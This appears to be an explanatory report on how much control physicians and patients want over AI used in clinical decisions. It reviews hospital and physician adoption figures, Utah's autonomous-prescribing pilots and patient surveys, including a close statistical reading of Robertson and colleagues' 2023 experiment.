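# Physician control and informed consent when AI is used in clinical decisions: what patients want and what the law requires

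## What do physician control and patient consent mean when AI is used in care?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in health care means software that finds patterns in medical data or writes text, and whose output is used in a patient's care. Predictive AI uses earlier patients' records to estimate, for example, how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Generative AI produces new text, such as consultation notes. Patients may not interact directly with either kind, because the output often goes to a doctor or into the medical record.

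Physician control and patient consent concern how much power the doctor has over the software and how much the patient has. Phelps, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, surveyed patients of a San Francisco health system that serves mainly vulnerable people. Large majorities wanted both a clinician to oversee the AI and the hospital to tell them when it used AI in their care. A hospital can provide either oversight or disclosure without the other, so it helps to treat the two separately from the start.

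### What the software does

In radiology, software marks suspicious areas on X-rays and other scans. On the wards, other software uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a risk score, such as the risk of a fall or sepsis. Decision-support software can suggest a diagnosis or treatment, in some cases by finding similar patients and showing how they fared. An ambient scribe records the consultation and drafts the clinical note. Other generative tools draft replies to the messages patients send through the clinic's portal, a secure website where they can also see their results.

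Take a patient who has a chest scan on which software flags a nodule, a small round spot in the lung that is usually harmless and occasionally an early cancer. This case can run in four ways:

- **The reviewed scan.** A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading images, looks at the flag and at the scan and writes the report.
- **The unreviewed scan.** Nobody looks. The software's result goes straight into the record and sets off a letter calling the patient back for another scan in three months.
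- **The treatment recommendation.** The software also recommends what to do about the nodule, say surgery rather than a period of watching, and the patient's doctor accepts or rejects the advice.
- **The drafted note.** The software plays no part in reading the scan. The radiologist finds the nodule unaided, and an ambient scribe drafts the note of the appointment at which a doctor explains it.

The last version looks the most harmless and often is, but if the draft puts the nodule in the wrong lung and the doctor signs it without noticing, the next doctor to open the record will start with the wrong location.

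### How widely clinicians use it

The latest national figures on AI use in US hospitals are for 2025. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), a team that includes researchers at the federal health IT office, analysed 2,203 hospitals' responses to an American Hospital Association survey. They estimate that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI. Generative AI was used by 77%, predictive AI by 69%, and both by about two thirds. Hospitals that reported using AI applied it to an average of nine of the sixteen listed tasks.

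The share of US hospitals using generative AI within their electronic health records nearly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*) to 61% in 2025. The later paper overstates this growth when it describes 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, because the 77% isn't limited to tools that work inside the record.

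Doctors report less AI use than hospitals do. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 ("augmented intelligence" is the association's term for AI). Of the 1,342 who answered the question about their practice, 72% named at least one use, 19% reported none, and 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives the share of physicians who use AI as 81%, but that figure includes the 9% who were unsure, so 72% is safer to use.

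| Task | Hospitals, 2025: Richwine and colleagues | Physicians, early 2026: American Medical Association |
|---|---|---|
| Writing visit notes | 73% | 28% (with charts and billing codes) |
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 70% | no figure |
| Helping to read images | 55% | no figure |
| Supporting clinical decisions | 54% | 17% (assistive diagnosis) |
| Drafting portal messages | 42% | 19% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% | no figure |

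The two columns count different things. In the hospital survey, one well-informed employee ticked the tasks for which the hospital used AI, so a hospital with an AI scribe in a single clinic counts the same as one with AI scribes everywhere. For the same reason, the 55% for images does not show how many scans AI helps to read. The physicians answered for their own practice, and the categories in the two surveys match only roughly. Physicians' most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which need not involve any particular patient's data. Some of the gap may also arise because doctors do not think of risk scores that run inside the medical record as AI. Patients have even less information about when AI is used. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, a Pew Research Center report by Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), found that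 46% of US adults were unsure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care.

### Assistive and autonomous AI

AI is assistive when a clinician receives its output and then decides, and autonomous when its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. The same software producing the same flag on a scan can be either, depending on whether a clinician reviews the scan. A treatment recommendation is assistive even when the stakes are high, because a doctor has to accept it before anything happens. A drafted note is also assistive, as long as the doctor reads it before signing.

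American doctors will meet the same words with other meanings in the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to classifying AI services in the code set with which they bill for their work. The panel in charge of the codes revised it in May 2026. There "assistive" covers only software that presents clinically relevant data without a score or a conclusion. Software that produces a new measure, such as a risk score, is "augmentative", and software that reaches an interpretation by itself is "autonomous", at one of three levels:

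- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or a treatment, and a physician must use judgement to implement or reject it.
- At Level II the action will go ahead, but the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to stop it first, for example through an alert.
- At Level III the software starts the action automatically and continues unless a physician steps in.

If the test is who decides the individual case, Level I is assistive, and Levels II and III are autonomous whenever the action proceeds unless the doctor objects. Dr. Frank, who co-chaired the working group behind the taxonomy, said in an American Medical Association article that autonomous devices would remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". At Level I, the physician judges every patient's case. At Level III, the physician typically judges a series of the software's actions together, and a patient who hears "oversight"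 could easily mistake one kind of supervision for the other.

A pilot in Utah reduces physician review of AI-written prescriptions in stages. Since October 2026, the company Nolla Health has offered acne prescriptions there that an AI program writes, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot covers eight creams and gels but no pills. In the first phase, which covers 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription in advance. The program then prescribes for another 400 without waiting for a physician, who looks over those prescriptions later in weekly batches. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, so some patients may get no physician review.

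Two other companies have Utah pilots with similar phases, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One of them, August AI, will authorise refills of existing prescriptions for stable adults but is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. Licensed prescribers will review each refill beforehand in the early phases and review refills afterwards in the later phases.

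### The doctor's control

Physician control is a doctor's authority over an AI tool. It has five parts, and the scan shows why using a single word for all of them can mislead.

The doctor may choose whether to use the tool at all. In a hospital, whoever buys the software often makes this choice, and the radiologist finds its flags already on the screen. In the American Medical Association's survey, 55% of physicians wanted to be consulted on the adoption of AI in their practice, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for it.

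Checking the output means comparing the software's flag with the scan itself, and perhaps with last year's scan. The final say determines whose judgement stands when the radiologist sees a blood vessel where the software has marked a nodule. Most patient surveys cover only the final say, but its value depends heavily on the checking. If a radiologist approves every flag without checking it, the patient gains nothing from the radiologist having the final say.

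Someone then has to explain the result. A doctor can tell the patient what the spot looks like and what usually happens with such spots, even when she cannot reconstruct why the software marked it. The treatment recommendation is harder to explain. A patient who asks "why surgery?" deserves a reason beyond the software's recommendation.

The last part is answering for the result to the patient, the profession and possibly a court. Doctors care a good deal about who bears this responsibility. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, clear liability rules ranked highest on average, and 31% put them first.

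These parts can fall to different people, or to nobody. HealthDay reports that every Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes the prescription. After the first 100 patients, prescriptions still look as if a doctor answers for the treatment, but no doctor has decided on them or checked them beforehand.

### The patient's control

Patients can have different degrees of control over the use of AI in their care. Notification means telling patients that AI is in use without asking them to agree, for example by stating in the appointment letter that software helps to read chest scans. Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to care after hearing what matters to the decision, and the law determines what the patient must be told. An opt-out lets a patient refuse the AI and still receive care, for example by having a radiologist read the scan without the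 software.

A patient can be told about AI without being asked for consent or allowed to opt out. Someone who reads the line in the letter can't change anything, short of going elsewhere. People also often consent without being able to opt out, as when a patient signs, freely in a sense, because the alternative is no scan. Consent to treatment can also be mistaken for consent to the use of AI. If the software recommends surgery and the doctor agrees, the patient will sign a form for the operation, which may not mention the software. Yam and colleagues asked separately how important it is to be told about AI, how much say people have over its use, and whether they would like more.

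A physician can have all five parts of physician control while the patient has none of the three parts of patient control. In the reviewed scan, the radiologist may choose the tool, check the flag, overrule it, explain the nodule and take responsibility for the report without the patient ever learning that software was involved.

The acne app is almost the reverse. Its users know they are dealing with AI because they signed up for it, and they can see a dermatologist instead. After the early phases, most of them may have no doctor reviewing their prescription. HealthDay reports that the app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month, while a typical dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300. Patients who cannot afford the visit have little practical ability to opt out.

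Doctors' priorities suggest that physician control and patient consent will not automatically develop together. In the American Medical Association's ranking, physicians put new requirements for patient consent and disclosure to patients last of seven factors that would make them trust and adopt AI. This suggests that they see little benefit to themselves in such rules, not necessarily that they oppose telling patients.

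### Three ways of asking patients what they want

Most of the evidence on patients' wishes comes from three kinds of study, and their results are not interchangeable.

An opinion survey asks everyone the same questions and counts the answers. Yam and colleagues surveyed 3,488 people chosen to represent all US adults, so their results are good evidence of how common a view is. The weakness of surveys is that a respondent can ask for a radiologist's review, a same-day result and a lower bill without having to say which to give up. The results also depend heavily on who replies. Phelps and colleagues heard from 313 patients, 5% of those they approached. They weighted the answers so that the sample resembled the hospital's patients, but weighting cannot fully make up for the 95% who did not reply.

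In a vignette experiment, respondents read about an imagined case whose details the researchers vary at random. For example, half might read that a radiologist reviewed the flagged nodule and half that nobody did, and then all of them rate their trust in the result. Because respondents are assigned at random, a difference in trust larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the review. This is better evidence of cause than a survey offers, but it applies only to the case described. A different disease or wording might make the effect smaller or larger.

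In a conjoint experiment, each respondent chooses between two clinics that differ in several ways, such as who reads the scan, how often the reading is right, how long the wait is and what it costs. Respondents usually make several such choices, each with a new combination of features. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature matters to respondents, and so how much extra accuracy would make up for the absence of a radiologist. They cannot tell how many people would refuse AI outright, because the design may never offer that choice. The clinics are also invented, and respondents have no nodule or bill of their own, so what they would do as patients remains partly a guess.

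## How many patients want the doctor to have the final say?

In the largest international survey of hospital patients, about four in five wanted a doctor to have the last word on a diagnosis. That is a large majority, but well below the near-universal preference that people sometimes take this research to show. Of the figures above 90%, one excludes undecided patients and others come from conversations with small groups.

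### The survey in 43 countries

Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, gathered questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. They asked patients to suppose that an AI was about as accurate as doctors, and then to pick one of five ways of reaching a diagnosis. Of the 12,652 who answered:

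- 72.9% wanted AI and doctors to work together, with the doctors making the final decision.
- 13.6% wanted AI and doctors to work together with equal authority.
- 6.6% wanted doctors to make the diagnosis alone.
- 4.4% wanted the AI to make the diagnosis alone.
- 2.5% wanted AI and doctors to work together, with the AI making the final decision.

Therefore, 10,051 of these patients, or 79.4%, chose an option that gives a doctor the final say (adding the rounded percentages gives 79.5%), and 6.9% chose one that gives it to the AI. The patients who chose equal authority are hard to classify because that option does not specify what happens when the software marks a nodule and the radiologist thinks it is a blood vessel, but they could have chosen to put the doctor above the AI and did not.

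| Region | Patients who answered | Doctor decides, with AI's help | Doctor decides, with or without AI | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5,012 | 76.9% | 83.8% | 4.8% |
| Asia | 3,305 | 66.9% | 72.9% | 10.0% |
| North America | 2,157 | 73.9% | 79.0% | 7.1% |
| South America | 1,244 | 72.0% | 81.1% | 6.7% |
| Africa | 720 | 68.9% | 76.0% | 8.2% |
| Australia | 214 | 79.9% | 85.0% | 5.1% |

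The last two columns add up the counts that Busch and colleagues published, and the remaining patients in each region chose equal authority. In every region, a clear majority of patients want the doctor to have the final say, but one in ten patients in Asia would let the AI decide, about twice the share in Europe. This gap may be due as much to the hospitals as to the regions, since roughly a fifth of the variation in patients' answers was between hospitals. Busch and colleagues concluded that they could not meaningfully compare countries.

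The survey also used a convenience sample, made up of patients who were easy to reach. Local staff handed out the forms and displayed them in waiting rooms, and just over half of the respondents came from radiology departments, whose patients tend to be well enough to walk in. This could have lowered the share who wanted a doctor in charge, because sicker patients were warier of AI. Only 26.0% of those in very poor health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 50.4% of those in very good health. People who volunteer for a questionnaire about AI may also like or fear AI more than those who don't, and the combined effect of these biases is unknown.

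Patients also wanted AI whose reasoning they could follow. In the survey, 70.2% chose an AI with high accuracy and a clear path to its decision over one with higher accuracy but no clear path. The share was 80.3% in North America and 62.8% in Asia. This is good evidence that patients value explanations, but poor evidence of how much they value them, because the question did not specify how much accuracy they would lose. Someone willing to accept one extra missed cancer in ten thousand scans would have given the same answer as someone willing to accept one in twenty.

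### What happens to the undecided

The highest figure in a patient survey comes from *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues, 2021). Between February and May 2020, well before most people had used a chatbot, 229 patients who were about to have a CT or MRI scan at Cologne's university hospital completed its questionnaire.

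One question was whose diagnosis should stand if the doctor and the AI disagreed. The doctor got 153 votes and the AI got 6. Another 56 patients ticked the box for "don't know" or no opinion, and 14 left the question blank. How strong the support for the doctor looks depends on which of these people go into the denominator, the number by which one divides:

| Patients counted | Calculation | Share siding with the doctor |
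|---|---|---|
| Those who chose a side | 153 of 159 | 96.2% |
| Those who gave any answer | 153 of 215 | 71.2% |
| All patients in the study | 153 of 229 | 66.8% |

All three percentages are correct, but the paper's abstract includes only the 96.2%, which covers just the people who had an opinion. The 66.8% is the better measure of how many patients would back the doctor, and it should be read alongside the 24.5% who were undecided. Similarly, the 146 patients who backed the doctor's treatment plan were 94.8% of those who chose a side, but 63.8% of the full sample.

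"Don't know" is a reasonable answer to this question, which doesn't specify the disease, how often the AI is right, or whether the doctor has looked at the scan again since the disagreement. It is the best available option for a patient who would want to know these things before deciding.

The choice of denominator can also make the research look more varied than it is. Busch and colleagues write that in earlier studies 67% to 96% of patients preferred a diagnosis led by a doctor. They cite four studies for this range, including the Cologne survey, whose figures of 66.8% and 96.2% match the two ends. Part of the range may therefore come from counting the results of a single study in two ways.

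The result from 43 countries changes less when recalculated the same way. If the 1,154 patients who skipped the question are counted, the share who want a doctor to have the final say falls from 79.4% to 72.8%. However, the five options did not include "don't know", so patients without a view had to pick an arrangement or leave the question blank. Some of the 79.4% might have chosen "undecided" if it had been offered, as it was in Cologne.

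### AI without a doctor

Lennartz and colleagues got a much clearer result when they asked patients how acceptable AI would be with and without a doctor's supervision. On a scale from 1 to 5, patients rated supervised AI at 3.90 for diagnosis and unsupervised AI at 1.64. For treatment planning, the ratings were 3.77 and 1.57. These gaps of more than two points are very large on a scale that spans four, and they don't depend on excluding undecided respondents. The weakness is that "supervision" is ambiguous. In the Utah prescription pilots, it can mean checking a sample of cases afterwards.

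Acceptance also fell as the disease became more serious. The Cologne patients rated the use of AI at 3.77 for mild diseases, 3.29 for moderate ones and 2.97 for severe ones, a drop from mild approval to just under the midpoint. Most of them had experience of serious disease, since 62.9% had already had a cancer diagnosis. Busch and colleagues found a similar decline with a different question. In their survey, 11.4% rejected AI for any disease and 27.9% would allow it only for minor illnesses such as a cold. Another 26.7% would allow it for diseases up to moderate severity, such as appendicitis, and 34.0% would also accept it for cancer or major injuries. However, Busch and colleagues note that Robertson and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect of severity in a US study.

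*Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (McGhee, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) is a newer survey of 226 outpatients in Alabama who had come for a CT or MRI scan in the summer of 2024. It asked whether they would accept a screening scan read by AI without a radiologist. Of the 218 who answered, 65.6% would not accept it, 15.1% would, and 19.3% were neutral. The 15.1% is more than three times the share who chose AI alone in the 43-country survey, most likely because people will accept arrangements that are not their first choice.

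Among patients with household incomes above $120,000, 81.6% would refuse the AI-only scan, compared with 45.5% of those with incomes below $30,000. But the richer patients were also more likely to want AI applied to their images if strong evidence showed that it improved care (82.4%, compared with 57.1% of the poorest group). They seem to want both the software and the radiologist. Patients who struggle to get care may be less willing to turn down a scan, but McGhee and colleagues did not test this, and the low-income group had only 35 people.

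The Alabama survey has other problems. The medical student who recruited the patients did not record how many declined, so the response rate is unknown. The team did not test the questions beforehand, and it concedes that some of the wording, such as asking whether a doctor should "hide" an AI result, may have biased the answers.

### How wording moves the numbers

The share of people who want no AI at all can vary widely with the question asked. It was 6.6% in the 43-country survey. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) asked 524 US adults in November 2025 which scenario they would trust most if they needed a complex diagnosis, and 62.8% chose the doctor's own expertise alone. Another 26.7% preferred a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then uses AI to confirm it, and 7.8% preferred an AI diagnosis that a doctor reviews.

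These surveys differ in more than their wording. Kirchberger surveyed an online convenience panel two years later, and almost two thirds of his respondents were men and many had high incomes. But the questions are also likely to produce different answers. Busch and colleagues told patients to assume that the AI was as accurate as a doctor, while Kirchberger's respondents had to guess its accuracy for a case described as complex. A patient can also trust a doctor's unaided judgement most and still be happy for the doctor to use the software.

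Of Kirchberger's respondents, 97.3% chose a scenario in which a doctor diagnoses or confirms, and the other 2.7% chose "no preference" or "don't know". The 97.3% figure is very weak evidence that Americans want a doctor involved, because every scenario included a doctor and none let the AI decide.

Results also depend on whether patients can give a neutral answer. Busch and colleagues asked patients whether they preferred health care facilities that use AI, offering four answers with no neutral option, and 71.4% leaned towards AI. In Alabama, where a similar question about imaging centres included a neutral option, 62.8% of patients chose it and only 22.9% preferred the centre with AI. Much of the apparent support for AI in the larger survey may come from patients who did not much care but had to choose a side.

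The same patients can seem to hold different views depending on the question. Only 6.9% of those who answered Busch and colleagues' question about diagnosis gave the AI the final say, yet 42.9% agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. These answers are compatible, because a patient may trust an AI to make a decision and still prefer a doctor who can overrule it. Quoting only one of the figures would misrepresent their views.

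*Patients’ Attitudes Toward the Use of Artificial Intelligence as a Diagnostic Tool* (Baghdadi, Mobeirek and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 382 radiology outpatients in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. On a scale from 1 to 5, the patients gave an average of 3.31 to the statement that they would still prefer a doctor even if computers were better at evaluating scans, and 4.13 to the statement that humans always remain responsible when computers evaluate scans. They were close to neutral about who reads the scan but much firmer that a person should be responsible for the reading, a difference that a survey asking only about the final say would miss.

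### When the doctor and the AI actually disagree

People may also behave differently once they know what the disagreement is about. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) describes a vignette experiment in which 1,606 US adults imagined having a scan to screen for lung cancer. In one version, the radiologist measured a 7 mm nodule, put the risk of cancer at 1% to 2% and advised another scan in six months. The AI measured the same nodule at 9 mm, put the risk at 5% to 15% and recommended more imaging at once. Participants then chose which test to have.

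When the radiologist advised waiting and the AI recommended immediate imaging, 47.9% followed the radiologist. With no AI involved, 63.0% followed the same advice, so the AI's more worrying opinion lowered that share by about 15 percentage points. In another version, the radiologist recommended immediate imaging and the AI recommended waiting, and 64.5% followed the radiologist.

The swap shows how much weight each opinion carried. About 52% chose immediate imaging when the AI recommended it against the doctor's advice, and 64.5% when the doctor recommended it against the AI's. The doctor's opinion counted for more, but the gap of some 12 points is far smaller than 153 votes to 6. The participants were members of an online panel imagining a scan, and patients facing a radiologist in person might side with the doctor more often. Even so, the experiment is a strong reason not to treat the Cologne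 result as a prediction of what patients would do. Many people who back the doctor in principle may change their minds if the software has detected a possible cancer and the doctor proposes to wait.

### Better samples, looser questions

Two other recent sets of US results do not directly measure whether patients want the doctor to have the final say. In the San Francisco survey, Phelps and colleagues found that 82% of patients wanted clinicians to oversee AI. Around 64% would trust AI recommendations given to their doctor, for example about early signs of sepsis or a change in diabetes medication. A patient can want oversight without having decided whose view should prevail in a disagreement. The response rate was 5%, and even after weighting, the sample did not match the hospital's patients. The sample was 40% White and 30% Hispanic, while the hospital's patients were 22% White and 42%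 Hispanic.

The Ohio State polls have far better samples. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2024) commissioned a poll of 1,006 US adults in May 2024, and Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) repeated it with 1,007 in January 2026. The polling firm SSRS used a probability-based panel, whose members are randomly selected rather than volunteers, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. The share open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% to 42%. Each poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about 5 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 10-point fall.

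The published results include nothing on who should decide, so they don't show growing demand for doctors to be in charge. Someone who is not open to AI might want a doctor to overrule it or might not want it used at all. The choice of which results to publicise also matters. In its 2024 press release, the medical centre said that most Americans thought AI in health care was okay, and listed first the 75% who thought it important to use AI to minimise human errors, an aim that is hard to oppose. The release left out the less encouraging 52%, which Healio's *Survey* (2024) reported.

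The 2026 release also reports that 51% of adults surveyed had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional, which is hard to square with a strong wish for a doctor's judgement. The release gives neither the question nor the number of people who answered it, so the 51% may be a share of AI users only. If the figure is even roughly right, many people forgo a doctor's final say when they can make the decision themselves.

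### How strong a claim the surveys allow

Some small qualitative studies have found near-unanimous views. In the focus groups for *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, all participants but one felt strongly that AI should only be a tool in the hands of an experienced physician. Robertson and colleagues' near-unanimous result comes from 24 interviews and concerns reliance on the doctor's guidance. Their national experiment found an almost even split between an AI clinic and a human specialist. Interviews and focus groups can help explain why people hold a view, but they involve too few people to show how common it is.

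The surveys support the claim that most hospital patients want the doctor to make the final diagnosis if AI is about as accurate as a doctor. The best single estimate is 79%, or 73% with blank answers counted, and it comes from patients who volunteered. "Nearly all" is defensible only for the claim that patients want a doctor involved. In the 43-country survey, 95.6% of those who answered chose an arrangement in which a doctor takes some part, which is much less than having the final say.

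Even the 79% figure applies only to an AI assumed to be as accurate as the doctor. Nobody asked those patients what they would want if the AI were clearly better. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which better-than-specialist performance influenced people's choices more than a clinician's presence did.

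## What did Robertson and colleagues find in 2023?

*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona, and an online experiment with 2,675 US adults. The researchers used the interviews mainly to try out the experiment's imagined cases and generate hypotheses, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the interviews alone.

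### The interviews in Tucson

Between February and December 2020, the researchers recruited the 24 patients from local clinics and spoke to each for 30 to 60 minutes, in English or Spanish. Ten patients were White, eight Hispanic, three Black, two Native American and one Asian. Most were over 50, as expected of cardiac clinic patients, and half had a bachelor's or graduate degree.

The interviewers began by asking each patient to recall a difficult medical decision and who or what had influenced it. Patients most often named their primary care physician. When asked about doctors relying on computer systems for treatment decisions, some patients expressed fear or anxiety. Patients knew electronic records well but were much less familiar with diagnostic software, so the interviewers often had to distinguish between the two.

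The interviewers then presented imagined cases. In the mildest, a family doctor recommends changes to diet and exercise, partly on the advice of a computer system called MedX. Few patients reacted much to this. In the next, the patient feels tired and achy, and the doctor wants a second opinion from either an oncologist or an AI-driven lab. Patients could pick one or pay $1,000 to visit both. Most wanted to see only the oncologist, although the interviewer had just told them that the lab was more accurate.

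Opinion varied more on a test for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Patients could spend a night in a sleep clinic and have a physician interpret the results, or wear a device at home and have AI interpret them. Several had strong views because of their experience of sleep clinics, so their answers may reflect feelings about a night away from home as much as about AI.

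In the finding that people cite, patients "nearly uniformly" said that they would rely heavily on their physicians to guide their choice of whether to use AI for their diagnosis or treatment. This covers only one of the five parts of physician control, the choice of tool, and the patients described a doctor who guides that choice rather than makes it. The finding doesn't show whose judgement they would want to stand if the doctor and the AI disagreed. The paper also gives no count for "nearly uniformly".

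Other qualitative research has found similar views in some patients. In *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, some patients wanted doctors to take responsibility for AI and decide whether and when to use it. According to the paper, this reliance may come from seeing AI as unavoidable and complex rather than from an active decision. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some participants trusted their physician to judge when AI might help.

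Most of the Tucson patients also said they would generally want to know if AI was used. This fits with wanting advice on whether to use AI, since a patient who wants that advice has to know that somebody is considering it. Robertson and colleagues read the wish to know as a sign that the use of AI is material to informed consent, meaning important enough to the patient's decision that the doctor must disclose it. But wanting to know does not by itself show materiality, because people often want to know facts that would not change their decision, and the law has its own tests of materiality. The researchers also seem to have had the idea that AI use is material before the interviews, because their slides, *Diverse Patient Attitudes Towards AI in Healthcare*, list it among the reasons for doing the study.

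Some of the patients' other remarks directly shaped the experiment. Several patients trusted a human physician more than an AI to fit treatment to their situation. Others, especially those who were not White, distrusted the health system as a whole and recalled times when nobody had listened to them. Several said their belief in God mattered to their medical decisions, and some were confident that God would work through human physicians.

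### The choice between a specialist and an AI clinic

The polling firm YouGov ran the experiment in January and February 2021. Its final sample had 650 White, 575 Black, 550 Latino, 550 Asian and 350 Native American adults. Minorities made up a larger share of the sample than of the population, which allowed the researchers to compare groups. For national estimates, they weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, education and region.

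Each respondent imagined visiting a family doctor with signs of either sleep apnoea or leukaemia, a blood cancer that can be fatal. The doctor said they could get a diagnosis from Dr. Williams, a specialist physician, or at Med-X, a clinic where a nurse would take the samples and the analysis would be "done entirely by a machine using artificial intelligence". Respondents also read that the AI became more accurate with every case, and that Med-X would add their data to it after removing identifying details. Their insurance would pay for only one of the two options, and their own costs would be the same either way.

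The researchers randomly varied eight features of this story. The odds ratios in the table show how much each feature multiplied the odds of choosing Med-X. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Feature | What varied | Odds ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Leukaemia or sleep apnoea | 0.98 | No |
| Accuracy | The doctor says that studies have proven the AI more accurate than specialists | 1.48 | Yes |
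| Listening | A trained counsellor at Med-X interviews the patient for 45 minutes | 1.27 | Yes |
| Tailoring | The AI uses 36 measurements and attributes to make a personal treatment plan | 1.11 | No |
| Racial bias | Careful design and testing keep the AI's advice free of racial bias | 1.10 | No |
| Financial bias | Careful design and testing keep the AI's advice free of financial bias | 1.10 | No |
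| Doctor's promise | The family doctor will explain the results and incorporate them into an opinion | 0.88 | No |
| Nudge | The doctor recommends Med-X to all patients, and appointments are available | 1.25 | Yes |

The study was a factorial experiment. Eight features with two versions each made 256 possible stories, too many to compare one by one, so the researchers measured the effect of each feature separately. For the accuracy statement, they compared the half of the sample who read it with the half who didn't, while the other seven features varied at random in both halves. Every respondent therefore counted in all eight comparisons.

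### An almost even split

After weighting, 52.9% chose Dr. Williams and 47.1% chose Med-X. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 1.9 points, and weighting widens it, so this is only weak evidence that a majority of Americans preferred the doctor.

Descriptions of this result vary. The paper's abstract describes respondents as almost evenly split, while its results section describes substantial resistance to AI. A University of Arizona Health Sciences press release, *Would you trust an AI doctor?* (2023), reported that more than half of people don't fully trust medical advice from AI. A later University of Arizona headline, *Slepian Co-Authors Study Showing 47% of Americans Open to AI Doctors* (2023), presented the same numbers as encouraging. Both the press release and the headline misstate the result, because respondents had to pick one clinic. Someone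 who trusts AI, or is open to it, could still prefer Dr. Williams when insurance covers only one clinic.

The 47.1% is also an average over all versions of the story. Six of the eight features were favourable statements about Med-X, and each respondent had an even chance of reading each one, so respondents read three on average. About one in 64 read none of them, and nobody read similar praise of Dr. Williams. Fewer respondents would probably have chosen Med-X if its description had been plainer, although other details of the story may have discouraged them from choosing it. One respondent, quoted in the researchers' slides, objected that no medical information is anonymous or secure once it is in a database.

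### What changed people's choices

It is easy to misread an odds ratio of 1.48 as meaning that 48% more people chose Med-X. Odds compare the people who choose something with the people who don't. Suppose that 45% would choose Med-X without the accuracy statement:

- The odds of choosing it are 45 to 55, or 0.82.
- Multiplying 0.82 by 1.48 gives new odds of 1.21.
- Dividing 1.21 by 2.21 (the odds plus one) turns them back into a probability of 0.55.

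The statement would therefore raise a share of 45% to about 55%, while a 48% increase would raise it to 67%. The counsellor and the nudge would each raise it to about 51%. The 45% is only an illustration, because the paper doesn't give the share for each version of the story. The starting share matters, since the statement's odds ratio would raise a share of 10% to only 14%.

The evidence for accuracy is the strongest. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.24 to 1.77. The intervals for the counsellor (1.07 to 1.52) and the nudge (1.05 to 1.50) come much closer to no effect. Making eight comparisons also raises the chance that one looks significant by luck. A strict correction divides the usual 5% threshold by eight, to about 0.6%. The p-value for accuracy is well below that threshold, while those for the counsellor (0.8%) and the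 nudge (1.3%) are just above it.

Ten points is a modest gain for such a strong claim. On the illustrative figures, 45% of respondents would still choose the specialist after their own doctor told them that studies in leading journals had proven the AI better than specialists. Most of the Tucson patients had likewise chosen the less accurate oncologist. Some respondents may not have believed the claim, and others may have wanted something from a doctor besides accuracy. One wrote that they chose the doctor so they could ask questions and because a human felt more comfortable than a machine.

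Nearly everyone interviewed in Tucson expected to rely heavily on the doctor's guidance, but in the experiment a doctor who recommended Med-X to all patients changed the choice of only about six people in a hundred. The experiment probably understates doctors' influence somewhat, because the imaginary doctor added that the choice was the patient's, and Robertson and colleagues suspect that real patients would more readily follow a doctor they know. The accuracy statement also came from the doctor. If the doctor both recommended Med-X and made that statement, the share choosing Med-X would rise from 45% to about 60%, provided that the two effects multiply, as the researchers' statistical model assumes.

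A feature whose effect was not significant may still have made a difference. The published standard errors imply that the effects of tailoring and of the two statements about bias could each be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.3, so any of them might matter as much as the counsellor did. The slides sensibly list reassurance about bias under "maybe".

Disease severity made no significant difference either, whereas Lennartz and colleagues found that acceptance of AI fell as the disease became more serious. In *Barriers and Facilitators to Patient Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a review of 61 studies including this one, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) also name severity as a factor that alters acceptance. The results may differ partly because the Cologne patients rated AI on its own, while the American respondents compared it with a specialist. A serious illness could make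 people more demanding of both AI and specialists.

### Who chose the AI clinic

The researchers also looked at which respondents chose Med-X. They could not randomly assign religion or education level, so these figures show associations, not causes.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio for choosing Med-X | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with White) | 0.73 | 0.55 to 0.96 |
| Native American (compared with White) | 1.37 | 1.01 to 1.87 |
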